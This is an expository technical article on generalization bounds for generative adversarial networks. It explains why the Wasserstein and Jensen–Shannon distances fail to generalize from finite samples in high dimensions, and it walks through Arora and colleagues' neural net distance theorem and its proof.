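# Generalization bounds for GANs under the neural net distance, and what they guarantee about generator quality

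## How a GAN is trained and what its success was thought to show

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from real examples, usually images, to produce new ones of the same kind. It has two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into synthetic examples and a discriminator that scores examples by how real they look. The two train against each other until, if all goes well, the discriminator can no longer tell synthetic examples from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

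Diffusion models, which produce a picture in many small denoising steps, have since overtaken GANs in image generation. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that industry still uses GANs where speed or fine control of the output matters most. Some newer methods also use adversarial training. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used a single adversarial objective to compress large text-to-image diffusion models into generators that need only one step. These generators scored better than the original many-step models on FID, a standard statistical measure of how closely generated images match real ones.

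A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much a result on a training sample can differ from the result on the population the sample came from. For classifiers, these bounds relate training error to test error, and the idea is old and fairly well understood. A GAN is trained through a contest between two networks on a finite sample, and it has no obvious test error. Researchers took some years to ask carefully what the outcome of that contest proves.

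### The game and its objective

The real distribution μ is the probability distribution of real data, and d is the number of coordinates in one data point. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has d = 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288. The generator G takes a random seed h, typically a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, and returns a point G(h) with d coordinates. The generated distribution ν is the distribution of G(h). One can sample from ν without a formula for it, by drawing a new seed and passing it through the network once. The discriminator D takes a point x and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "probably real".

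Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, wrote the contest in a form that covers the main variants:

min over G, max over D of  E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))]

Here E_μ is the average over real data, E_ν is the average over generated data, and φ is an increasing, concave function called the measuring function. The discriminator raises the total by scoring real points high and generated points low. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by moving its outputs to points the discriminator scores high.

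If ν equals μ, a point with score t contributes φ(t) + φ(1 − t). Because φ is concave, this sum never exceeds 2φ(1/2), so the discriminator can do no better than to answer 1/2 everywhere. The generator has won when the discriminator can only guess in this way.

Setting φ to the logarithm gives the original GAN, with objective E_μ[log D(x)] + E_ν[log(1 − D(x))] and a value of 2 log(1/2) = −log 4, about −1.39, when the generator wins. Because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero, practitioners often use the bounded substitute φ(t) = log(δ + (1 − δ)t) for some small δ. Setting φ(t) = t changes the objective to 1 + E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)]. Apart from the constant, this is the difference between two average scores. If real images average 0.8 and generated ones 0.3, the difference is 0.5. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) bases its variant on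 this difference and allows the score to be any real number instead of restricting it to the range from 0 to 1.

Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. The algorithm draws a small batch of real examples and a batch of seeds, and adjusts the discriminator's parameters to increase the objective. It then draws new seeds and adjusts the generator's parameters to decrease the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, while Arjovsky and colleagues used five. The generator's updates depend on the real data only through the discriminator's gradient.

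The generator's gradient can become very small early in training, when the discriminator assigns generated samples values near 0, because log(1 − D(G(h))) then changes little as the generator changes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximize log D(G(h)) instead, which gives a much larger gradient when D is near 0. The theory below concerns the plain min-max form.

### Samples, capacity and missing modes

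The true distribution μ is unknown, so training replaces the average over μ with the average over m examples drawn from it. The empirical distribution puts probability 1/m on each of the m observed samples. We write μ̂ for the empirical distribution of the real data and ν̂ for that of a finite batch of generated data. If three rolls of a fair die give 2, 5 and 5, the empirical distribution puts probability 1/3 on 2 and 2/3 on 5, though the die gives each face probability 1/6.

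The support of a distribution is, loosely, the set of outcomes it can produce. The die has a support of size six, and its empirical version has a support of size two. An empirical distribution on m samples has a support of size at most m, while the variety of natural images is practically unlimited.

In this literature, capacity means the number of adjustable parameters, and p is the number in the discriminator. A discriminator that only takes a weighted sum of the pixels in a 28 by 28 grey image and adds a constant has 785 parameters. Modern discriminators are far larger. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compares designs with roughly 25 million parameters in each network.

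GAN users worry most about mode collapse, in which the generator misses much of the variety in the real data. A mode is a peak of the distribution, a cluster of similar and likely outcomes. Goodfellow and colleagues already described a "Helvetica scenario" in which the generator sends too many seeds to the same output. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) reported that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator produces many pictures of one dog from different angles. In a toy example from the same tutorial, the real data form several Gaussian clusters in the plane. The generator produces one cluster at a time and switches to the next as soon as the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

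Huang and colleagues measured mode collapse on StackedMNIST, an image set with 1,000 equally common modes that a digit classifier can count. With the original loss, and penalties added to keep training stable, a small network covered 693 modes. The same network covered all 1,000 with a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image against a real one. The choice of loss therefore matters a good deal. The 307 missing modes would be hard to notice by eye, because every picture from a collapsed generator can look real.

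### Three ways to say how far apart two distributions are

Claiming that a generator has learned μ requires a measure of the distance from ν to μ. The three standard measures behave very differently, as a coin example shows. Let μ be the distribution of a fair coin and ν that of a coin that always lands heads, which is a simple case of mode collapse.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(μ‖ν) is the average, over draws from μ, of log(μ(x)/ν(x)). For the coins it is infinite, since tails has probability 1/2 under μ and zero under ν, whereas KL(ν‖μ) is only log 2, about 0.69. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that when μ is the data distribution and ν is the generator's, KL(μ‖ν) penalizes the generator heavily for leaving out part of the data and hardly at all for producing implausible samples. KL(ν‖μ) does the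 reverse.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric compromise. It compares each distribution with their even mixture and averages the two results:

JS(μ, ν) = ½ KL(μ‖(μ+ν)/2) + ½ KL(ν‖(μ+ν)/2)

The mixture of the two coins lands heads with probability 3/4, and the divergence is about 0.22. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap.

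The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth-mover distance, is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) informally defines the cost as mass times transport distance. If heads is at 0 and tails is at 1 on a line, half the mass has to travel a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance between the coins is 0.5.

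Unlike the JS and KL divergences, the Wasserstein distance distinguishes a near miss from a large one. Arjovsky and colleagues considered points spread evenly along a vertical line segment in the plane, and a second, parallel segment shifted sideways by θ. The Wasserstein distance between them is |θ|, which shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other. For every θ other than zero, the JS divergence is log 2 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. A generator very close to the target would therefore get the same JS value as one far away, and no gradient to move it closer.

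### The ideal analysis

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the argument that made a generator's win look like a strong result. They assumed that the discriminator D has unlimited capacity, meaning it can be any function, and they took averages over μ and ν themselves, which amounts to having unlimited data.

Fix the generator and look for the best discriminator. With μ(x) and ν(x) as the two densities, the objective is the integral over x of μ(x) log D(x) + ν(x) log(1 − D(x)). Because D may be any function, its value at one point places no constraint on its value at another, and one can maximize separately at each x. The expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which vanishes at y = a/(a + b). So the best discriminator is

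D*(x) = μ(x) / (μ(x) + ν(x))

Where real data are three times as dense as generated data, the optimal discriminator D* outputs 3/4. Its output determines the ratio of the real density μ to the generated density ν, since D*/(1 − D*) = μ/ν.

Now put D* back into the objective. Writing μ + ν as twice the even mixture pulls a term log(1/2) out of each average, and what remains is a pair of KL divergences to the mixture:

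max over D = −log 4 + 2 · JS(μ, ν)

Against an optimal discriminator, the generator therefore minimizes the JS divergence. The objective reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when ν = μ. On this reading, a successful generator has reproduced the data distribution exactly, including all its modes. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to ν = μ if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each update improves ν directly as a distribution. They acknowledged that real training instead adjusts the generator's parameters, for which they offered good empirical performance rather than a guarantee.

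The Wasserstein version rests on a classical theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. The theorem equates the Wasserstein distance with a largest gap in average scores:

W(μ, ν) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of  E_μ[f(x)] − E_ν[f(x)]

The right-hand side is the GAN objective with φ(t) = t, without its constant term, for a discriminator that can be any 1-Lipschitz function. (If the functions can be K times as steep, the value is K times as large.) A generator trained against the best such discriminator minimizes the Wasserstein distance. Arjovsky and colleagues also argued that training the discriminator to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from the generator concentrating its output on the points that a fixed discriminator scores highest.

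Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe the reduction to JS divergence as "the only theoretical justification" for the min-max objective. Many researchers also thought the divergence explained why GAN samples were sharp while those from rival methods were blurry. Goodfellow had shared that belief but gave it up in the tutorial. GANs trained to minimize KL divergence turned out just as sharp and just as prone to cover few modes, which suggested that the training procedure was responsible rather than the divergence.

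### Two assumptions that practice breaks

The ideal analysis assumes that the discriminator is chosen from an enormous class of functions and that there are enough samples to stand in for the true distributions. Arora and colleagues pointed out that no real GAN meets either assumption.

The derivation of D* sets the discriminator's score at each point independently, but a network's scores at different points all depend on the same p parameters. The Wasserstein GAN has the same problem. Arjovsky and colleagues kept its discriminator Lipschitz by clipping every weight to a small interval, such as −0.01 to 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. The clipped networks are only a subset of the Lipschitz functions, so the largest gap over these networks may be well below the Wasserstein distance, even after rescaling.

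An experiment by Arjovsky and Bottou suggests that ordinary training is far from the ideal. They trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes over the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, and its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the samples looked remarkably good. They explain this by arguing that real and generated images both lie on low-dimensional surfaces in pixel space. Two such surfaces almost never coincide, so the JS divergence is at its maximum of log 2 however close together they are. The discriminator in the original run was evidently far from D*, and the formula with the JS divergence does not apply to a generator that performs well against a discriminator like that.

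The other problem is sample size. The number of well-separated directions in d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d, and Arora and colleagues point out that μ could have a peak in each. The ideal analysis might therefore require exponentially many examples. With d = 12,288, no dataset is nearly that large. CelebA, the face photographs they used in their experiments, has a little over 200,000.

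Repairing the first assumption makes the second worse. A discriminator with unlimited capacity could memorize the m training images, score them 1 and score everything else 0, so it would reject even a perfect generator's images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave overfitting on finite datasets as one reason not to optimize the discriminator fully at each step. Practical GANs therefore need a limited discriminator, which the ideal analysis rules out.

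Suppose training has gone as well as it can, so that a discriminator with p parameters cannot separate m real samples from a comparable number of generated ones. Arora and colleagues asked whether ν must then be close to μ, and in what sense. Their positive answer uses a weaker measure of closeness, the neural net distance, which the discriminator networks define.

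## Defining generalization, and why two standard distances fail the definition

At the end of training, one can compute only the distance between two finite samples: m real examples and a batch of generated ones. Arora and colleagues gave a definition of when that number can stand in for the distance between the distributions themselves. Let dist(·,·) be any measure of how far apart two distributions are. A generated distribution ν generalizes under this measure, with m training examples and error ε, if with high probability

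|dist(μ, ν) − dist(μ̂, ν̂)| ≤ ε

The first term is the population distance, which should be small but which we cannot calculate because μ is unknown. The second is the empirical distance, which we can measure and reduce during training. To get ν̂, we draw a polynomial number of fresh samples from ν after training has fixed the generator.

"Polynomial" means that the number of generated samples may grow like a fixed power of the other quantities in the problem, but not exponentially, because training has to finish in a reasonable time. The number may still be much larger than m. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) point out that the CIFAR-10 image set has 50,000 training examples, while a typical GAN can easily generate 50 million images.

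The generated samples have to be fresh because training adapts the generator to the seeds it has used, so its outputs on those seeds may not be typical. Drawing new seeds removes this dependence and takes very little computation. The real examples cannot be redrawn this way. Training uses the same m examples throughout, so the generator depends on μ̂, and any overfitting comes from that dependence.

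The definition concerns only the gap between two numbers, as with a classifier's training and test error. A useless classifier can therefore generalize very well. For example, one that answers "cat" to every picture has nearly the same error rate on training and test data.

A bad generator can pass in the same way. Take the fair coin from the previous section as μ and the coin that always lands heads as ν. The true Wasserstein distance is 0.5. With 1,000 flips of each coin, the empirical distance is simply the fraction of tails among the real flips, which falls within about 0.03 of 0.5 in 95 per cent of cases. The collapsed generator generalizes, because the measurement correctly reports that it is bad. (Later papers also bound the excess distance, meaning how much further from μ the trained generator is than the best one in its class, a quantity that *A Statistical Learning Perspective on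 Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) keeps separate from the error in estimating a distance.)

Definition 1 is therefore a modest requirement. The Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence both fail it, even for a very simple distribution.

### Two samples from one Gaussian

Suppose the generator matches the real distribution exactly, so ν = μ and the true distance is zero. Let μ be the d-dimensional Gaussian N(0, I/d), and suppose we draw m real points and m generated points. By Theorem B.1 of Arora and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance between the two samples is at least 1.1 and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum, with probability at least 1 − m²e^(−cd) for some constant c > 0. This probability is very close to 1 when log m is much smaller than d.

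The proof for the Wasserstein distance starts with one real point x and one generated point y. Each coordinate of x − y has variance 2/d, so the squared distance between the points, a sum of d squared coordinates, averages 2. Because this sum has many independent terms, it is rarely far from its average. Its standard deviation is √(8/d), or about 0.026 for 64 by 64 colour images, where d = 12,288. Almost every pair of points is therefore about √2, or 1.41, apart. A pair closer than 1.1 would have a squared distance below 1.21, and by the usual tail bound for sums of squared Gaussians, the probability of that is at most about e^(−0.054d).

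The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). There are m² pairs of a real and a generated point, so the chance that any pair is closer than 1.1 is at most m²e^(−0.054d). With 200,000 samples, m² is about e^24 and the other factor is about e^(−660). The number of samples would have to exceed 10^140 before this bound became useless.

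The Wasserstein distance follows at once. Whatever the transport plan, every bit of mass travels from a real sample to a generated one, and each such journey is at least 1.1 long. The average journey is then at least 1.1 as well. (The printed proof gives the closest pair a distance of at least 1, which is too little for the conclusion, but the constant it chooses actually yields √1.9, about 1.38.)

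One can also write down a discriminator that achieves this gap. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest generated sample. This function is 1-Lipschitz, equals zero on every generated sample and is at least 1.1 on every real one. The result needs the full class of 1-Lipschitz functions. Arora and colleagues restrict the functions in one of their examples to values between 0 and 1, which would cap the gap at 1.

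The Jensen–Shannon divergence fails because two independent samples from a continuous distribution have no point in common, with probability 1, and the divergence between distributions that do not overlap is always log 2. This argument does not depend on distances between points, so it holds in any dimension and for any finite sample size.

Practitioners sometimes add noise to the samples during training, which makes the two distributions overlap. Theorem B.1 covers the case where Gaussian noise N(0, σ²I/d) turns each sample point into a small cloud of radius about σ. If σ is below a small constant divided by √(log m), the divergence still exceeds log 2 − 1/m.

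The proof uses the fact that the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals log 2 minus the average uncertainty (entropy) that remains about which of the two distributions a point came from. The 2m samples are more than 1 apart, so balls of radius 0.2 around them do not touch. Together the balls contain all but a fraction 1/(2m) of the mass. Inside each ball, one density is at least m² times the other, so there is almost no doubt about which distribution a point came from. The uncertainty can be as high as log 2 outside the balls, but very little mass is there. The average uncertainty therefore stays below 1/m, and the divergence is within 1/m of log 2.

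Lemma 1 in the same paper shows that μ itself is far from its empirical version μ̂, even when the sample is large. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is again log 2, because μ̂ puts all its mass on m points to which μ gives probability zero. For the Wasserstein distance, a fresh draw from μ lies more than 1.2 from all m samples with probability close to 1, so turning μ into μ̂ means moving mass an average distance of at least 1.1.

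### The generators that these distances favour

Lemma 1 matters because a generator can reproduce μ̂. Suppose it has stored the m training examples and outputs one of them at random, so that ν = μ̂. Its true Wasserstein distance from μ is at least 1.1, but the empirical distance is smaller. In a batch of m generated samples, about 37 per cent of the training examples are missing by chance, and the empirical distance is about 0.5. In a batch of 100m samples, every example appears close to 100 times, and the distance falls to about 0.06.

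According to Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a sufficiently large class of generator networks can approximate the empirical distribution as closely as one likes in Wasserstein distance.

Arora and colleagues also mention a generator that outputs only the origin. Every draw from μ has length close to 1, so the true and empirical distances of this collapsed generator are both about 1. The table compares the three generators on the Gaussian example, with m far below e^d and 100m generated samples. The last column uses m real examples that were not used in training in place of the training data.

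| Generator | True Wasserstein distance | Measured on training data | Measured on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces μ exactly | 0 | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| Always outputs the origin | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Outputs stored training examples | about 1.4 | about 0.06 | about 1.4 |

The measurement on training data ranks the three generators in the reverse of the correct order. A generator that happened to reach μ would get a poor score, and further training could move it away from μ. Arora and colleagues conclude that the generator can win against such a powerful discriminator only by memorizing the training examples.

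Classifiers are usually tested for overfitting on held-out data. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) requires the same for generators, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by memorizing the training set. In the Gaussian example, using held-out data removes the reward for memorizing, but the distances still don't rank the generators correctly. Under one distance, the perfect generator ties with the memorizing one, and the generator with a single output beats both. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, all three score log 2.

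A distance of this kind, when computed from samples, tends to come out too high because it is a maximum over discriminators, and the maximum is reached by whichever function best fits the chance differences between the two samples. For the perfect generator, whose true distance is zero, it cannot come out too low. A classifier's error rate on fresh data does not have this bias, because it is an average of separate mistakes and comes out too high about as often as too low.

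Experiments on images show a similar pattern. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) compares a perfect generator, which returns actual images from the dataset, with k-medians clustering, which divides the data into k groups and represents each group by a central point. For images, this point is a blurry average. Measured batch by batch, the real images had a larger Wasserstein distance from the data than the blurry averages did. The generator that always outputs the origin shows the same effect with k = 1.

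The same paper trained two Wasserstein GANs on face photographs. One estimated the Wasserstein distance between batches very accurately but produced blurry faces, while the other estimated it badly but produced realistic ones. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute this only partly to small samples. They also argue that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are, a problem that more data would not fix.

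Memorizing the training set can also score better than a GAN under measures other than these two. Gulrajani and colleagues computed FID, for which lower is better, for a GAN and for a model that just returned the training set. The GAN scored 38.6 against both the training and test images. The stored training set scored 0.51 against the training images and 5.63 against the test images, so it scored better than the GAN even on held-out data.

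### How many samples the Wasserstein distance needs

The empirical Wasserstein distance converges to the true one as the sample size m grows. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace the basic rate to a 1968 result by Dudley. If μ has a density in d dimensions, the expected distance between μ and μ̂ is at least a constant times m^(−1/d). If d is above 2 and μ lies in a bounded region, the expected distance is also at most another constant times m^(−1/d), so the rate cannot be improved in general.

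Fournier and Guillin (2013) explain the lower bound in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. If μ is uniform on a d-dimensional cube, the cube can be divided into about m equal small cubes with sides proportional to m^(−1/d). After m samples are drawn, about 37 per cent of the small cubes are empty on average. Much of the mass in an empty cube is at least a fixed fraction of a side length from the nearest sample. That mass has to travel at least this far, so the Wasserstein distance cannot shrink faster than m^(−1/d).

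Under this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times as much in three dimensions, about a thousand times in ten and about a million times in twenty. With m = 200,000 samples in d = 12,288 dimensions, m^(−1/d) is 0.999, so the data has hardly reduced the error.

This difficulty disappears in low dimensions. Fournier and Guillin's bounds for distributions without heavy tails shrink like m^(−1/2) in one dimension and like m^(−1/2) log m in two. For the uniform distribution on a square, the error is proportional to √(log m / m). With 10,000 samples this expression is about 0.03, whereas m^(−1/d) for d = 20 is still 0.63. Ten thousand samples are enough to put one near every part of a square, but doing the same in twenty dimensions would take an astronomical number. The proof of Theorem B.1 also fails in the plane, because e^(−0.054d) is then about 0.9, which is too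 large for the union bound to be useful. GAN experiments on clusters of points in the plane, which are common in this literature, therefore cannot show the failure of the Wasserstein distance, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence still fails there.

A serious objection to applying Theorem B.1 directly to images is that they do not fill the space of pixels. Weed and Bach show that the rate of convergence depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, and that convergence can be much faster at first than in the long run. Stanczuk and colleagues cite estimates of this dimension of about 20 for CIFAR-10 and for the CelebA face photographs, and at d = 20 the theorem's bound is vacuous for any realistic dataset.

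The slow rate remains a problem. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional standard Gaussian and measured the Wasserstein distance between them, which should approach zero as the samples grow. It was still large with 10,000 points in each sample. They estimated that an error of 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples and an error of 0.01 more than 10^40. These estimates extrapolate over many orders of magnitude, but they agree with the theoretical rate, at which reducing the error tenfold in 20 dimensions requires 10^20 times as much data.

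For any one function chosen in advance, the average over m samples still approaches the true average at the rate 1/√m in every dimension, provided the function's variance is bounded. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore reads the Gaussian example as a warning about the choice of metric, since the same samples may estimate many simple averages accurately. The problem comes from taking a maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, a class so rich that some function in it fits almost any chance feature of the sample.

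Trained discriminators do not seem to come near that maximum. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a discriminator for 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, whose exact Wasserstein distance is 41.21. After they corrected for the discriminator's slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the true value. The function in the proof of Theorem B.1, the distance to the nearest generated sample, would be much harder to learn. Writing it out directly for 200,000 images with 12,288 coordinates each requires about 2.5 billion numbers, roughly a hundred times the parameter count of the discriminators that Huang and colleagues compared. Arora and colleagues therefore took the maximum only over discriminators with p parameters.

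## The neural net distance and the proof that it generalizes

Arora and colleagues kept the maximum over discriminators but made the class of discriminators part of the definition. Let F be a set of functions that give each data point a score between 0 and 1, and suppose that whenever F contains D it also contains 1 − D. For a concave measuring function φ, the F-distance between μ and ν is

d_{F,φ}(μ, ν) = sup over D in F of { E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))] } − 2φ(1/2)

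The supremum (sup) is the maximum over D, or the value the expression approaches if no single D attains a maximum. The expression in braces is the GAN objective. It equals 2φ(1/2) when the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so subtracting this constant makes the distance zero when no discriminator can do better than guessing.

With φ(t) = t the constants cancel and the definition becomes

d_F(μ, ν) = sup over D in F of | E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)] |

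The absolute value changes nothing, because replacing D by 1 − D reverses the sign of the difference. When F consists of the neural networks of some fixed design with p parameters, d_F is the neural net distance. Other choices of F and φ give familiar measures:

| Discriminators in F | φ(t) | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|
| All functions with scores from 0 to 1 | log t | Twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence |
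| All functions with scores from 0 to 1 | t | Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any one event |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions with scores from 0 to 1 | t | Wasserstein distance, with the cost of each journey capped at 1 |
| Neural networks with p parameters | log t | Objective of the original GAN, shifted by a constant |
| Neural networks with p parameters | t | Neural net distance |

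Arora and colleagues give the first entry as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the maximum in the ideal analysis was −log 4 + 2 · JS, which leaves 2 · JS once the constant is removed. The third entry has a cap because scores are restricted to the range from 0 to 1. The cap has no effect if all the data lie within a distance of 1 of each other, and images can be rescaled to meet this condition.

For the fair coin and the coin that always lands heads, the first measure is 0.43 and the second is 0.5. If F contained only constant functions, the distance would be zero, because a constant score has the same average on both coins. Enlarging F never decreases the distance.

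### Why it is only a pseudometric

A metric must be symmetric, satisfy the triangle inequality and be zero only between identical distributions. The distance d_F always has the first two properties. The triangle inequality holds because, for any D and any third distribution ρ, the gap in average score between μ and ρ is at most the gap between μ and ν plus the gap between ν and ρ. Taking the supremum of each term over D preserves the inequality.

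The third property can fail, which makes d_F a pseudometric. Suppose F contains only linear scores, D(x) = ax + b. A fair coin with faces marked 0 and 1 has an average score of a/2 + b, and so does a distribution that always returns 1/2. Their distance is zero although they have no outcome in common. *On the Approximation of Posterior Laws in Compound Loss Models* (Arandjelović, Shevchenko and Tzougas, 2026) notes that d_F is a metric if F separates the distributions under consideration, meaning that any two of them have different average scores under some function in F.

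This condition is easy to meet. A single artificial neuron can compute a function that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if they assign the same probability to every half-space, the region on one side of such a boundary. A very small network class can therefore define a true metric. For GANs, the practical concern is that very different distributions may be so close in d_F that no one could distinguish the distance from zero.

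With other measuring functions, even the triangle inequality can fail, as it does for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In those cases the "F-distance" is not strictly a distance, and Arora and colleagues also use the word "divergence".

### What a Wasserstein GAN minimizes

The discriminators of a Wasserstein GAN are neural networks, so if their scores are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the GAN's objective is the neural net distance between the empirical distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues could equate this objective with a multiple of the Wasserstein distance only by assuming that one of their clipped networks attained the maximum over all Lipschitz functions, which they called "a pretty strong assumption".

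Sohn and Song (2024) show in *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* that, under their conditions on the weights and activation functions, the neural distance is at least the Wasserstein distance minus ω. Here ω is the error with which the networks can approximate an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function. In thousands of dimensions, ω need not be small for a network of practical size.

The measured shortfall is large even in two dimensions. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on eight Gaussian clusters, where 1,000 samples are enough to compute the Wasserstein distance accurately. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the GAN's loss, after correction for the discriminator's slope. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large here, so the discriminator must have been far from optimal.

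Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, built pairs of high-dimensional distributions, including distributions of images, whose Wasserstein distance they knew exactly. They tested the methods that popular Wasserstein GANs use to estimate it. None of the methods computed the distance accurately in high dimensions, though many gave a meaningful approximation of its gradient. The generator's updates use only the gradient, which may be why these GANs train well despite poor estimates of the distance.

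Arjovsky and colleagues' successful experiments therefore do not conflict with the Gaussian example, because they minimized a different quantity that does generalize.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 of Arora and colleagues applies, under three further assumptions, to any two distributions μ and ν whose empirical versions μ̂ and ν̂ each contain at least m independent samples.

- The measuring function φ takes values between −Δ and Δ, and it is L_φ-Lipschitz, so its slope never exceeds L_φ.
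- A vector v of p numbers specifies each discriminator D_v, and all these vectors lie in a ball of radius 1. Any bounded set of parameters can be rescaled to fit.
- The discriminators are L-Lipschitz in their parameters: for every input x, the scores D_v(x) and D_v′(x) differ by at most L times the distance between v and v′.

There is then a universal constant c such that, if

m ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε) / ε²

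then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p),

|d_{F,φ}(μ̂, ν̂) − d_{F,φ}(μ, ν)| ≤ ε

The dimension d does not appear in the condition, and μ can have any shape and any number of modes. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the number of discriminator parameters and to 1/ε².

The third assumption limits how fast the output can change as the parameters vary, with the input held fixed. The Lipschitz condition in the Wasserstein distance applies to changes in the input instead. For a linear score of a 64 by 64 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, L is the greatest possible length of the image vector, √12,288, or about 111. For deep networks, L can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This is acceptable because the bound depends on L only through its logarithm.

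The first assumption rules out the plain logarithm of the original GAN, whose value and slope are both unbounded near zero. With that logarithm, a single real image with a score close enough to zero could change the sample average by any amount, so no sample size would guarantee an accurate average for every discriminator.

The bounded substitute φ(t) = log(δ + (1 − δ)t) avoids the problem because its values lie between log δ and 0 and its slope is at most 1/δ. With δ = 0.01, one can take Δ = 4.6 and L_φ = 100. The factor Δ² then makes the required sample size about 21 times larger than with Δ = 1. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (Kühl and Gottschalk, 2026) keeps the plain logarithm and instead requires every discriminator score to stay between B and 1 − B for some B above zero. This also limits the size and slope of the logarithm.

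### The proof

The proof shows that the average over one sample is accurate first for one discriminator, then for a large finite set of them, and finally for all discriminators.

Start with a single discriminator D_v, chosen before anyone draws the samples. The m values φ(D_v(x)) on the real samples are independent numbers between −Δ and Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, gives

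P( |E_μ[φ(D_v)] − E_μ̂[φ(D_v)]| ≥ ε/4 ) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²m / (32Δ²))

For Δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and m = 100,000, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10^(−14), so a modest dataset is more than enough for one discriminator fixed in advance.

However, training selects the discriminator using the samples, and it favors one that exaggerates the differences between them. The bound must therefore hold for every discriminator at once. There are infinitely many, but those with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so it is enough to prove the bound for a suitable finite set and allow for the small differences in score.

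Such a set is called an ε-net. Here every allowed parameter vector must lie within r = ε/(8 L L_φ) of some member. We can build one by repeatedly adding an allowed vector that is more than r from all those already chosen, until none remain. Balls of radius r/2 around the chosen vectors do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2. Comparing volumes in p dimensions shows that the number N of chosen vectors is at most (1 + 2/r)^p. This bound is enormous, but its logarithm is only p log(1 + 2/r).

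By the union bound, the probability that any of the N discriminators has an error of ε/4 or more is at most N times the bound for one. The same argument applies to the generated samples, with φ(1 − D_v) in place of φ(D_v). For the two failure probabilities to add up to no more than e^(−p), it is enough that

m ≥ 32Δ² (log N + p + log 4) / ε²

Since log N is at most p times a logarithm, this has the form stated in the theorem. Once m is somewhat larger than p, the exponentially small probability of error for each discriminator offsets their exponentially large number.

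Now take any discriminator D_v, including one chosen after looking at the data, and let D_v′ be the nearest member of the net. At every input, φ(D_v) and φ(D_v′) differ by at most L_φ × L × r = ε/8. Replacing v by v′ therefore changes the average over μ by at most ε/8 and the average over μ̂ by at most ε/8. The two averages for v′ differ by at most ε/4, so the averages for v differ by at most

ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2

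The generated half of the objective has the same error bound, which makes the total error at most ε for every discriminator.

The last step extends the bound from individual discriminators to the supremum. Let D be the best discriminator for the true distributions. Its objective is at most ε lower on the samples, where the best discriminator does at least as well as D. Hence d_{F,φ}(μ̂, ν̂) ≥ d_{F,φ}(μ, ν) − ε. The same argument, starting with the best discriminator for the samples, gives d_{F,φ}(μ, ν) ≥ d_{F,φ}(μ̂, ν̂) − ε, and the two inequalities prove the theorem. (If no discriminator is exactly optimal, the argument works with one that is arbitrarily close.) The published proof contains several misprints, including a reversed inequality after the union bound and an exponent that is 16 times too large, but none of them affects the result.

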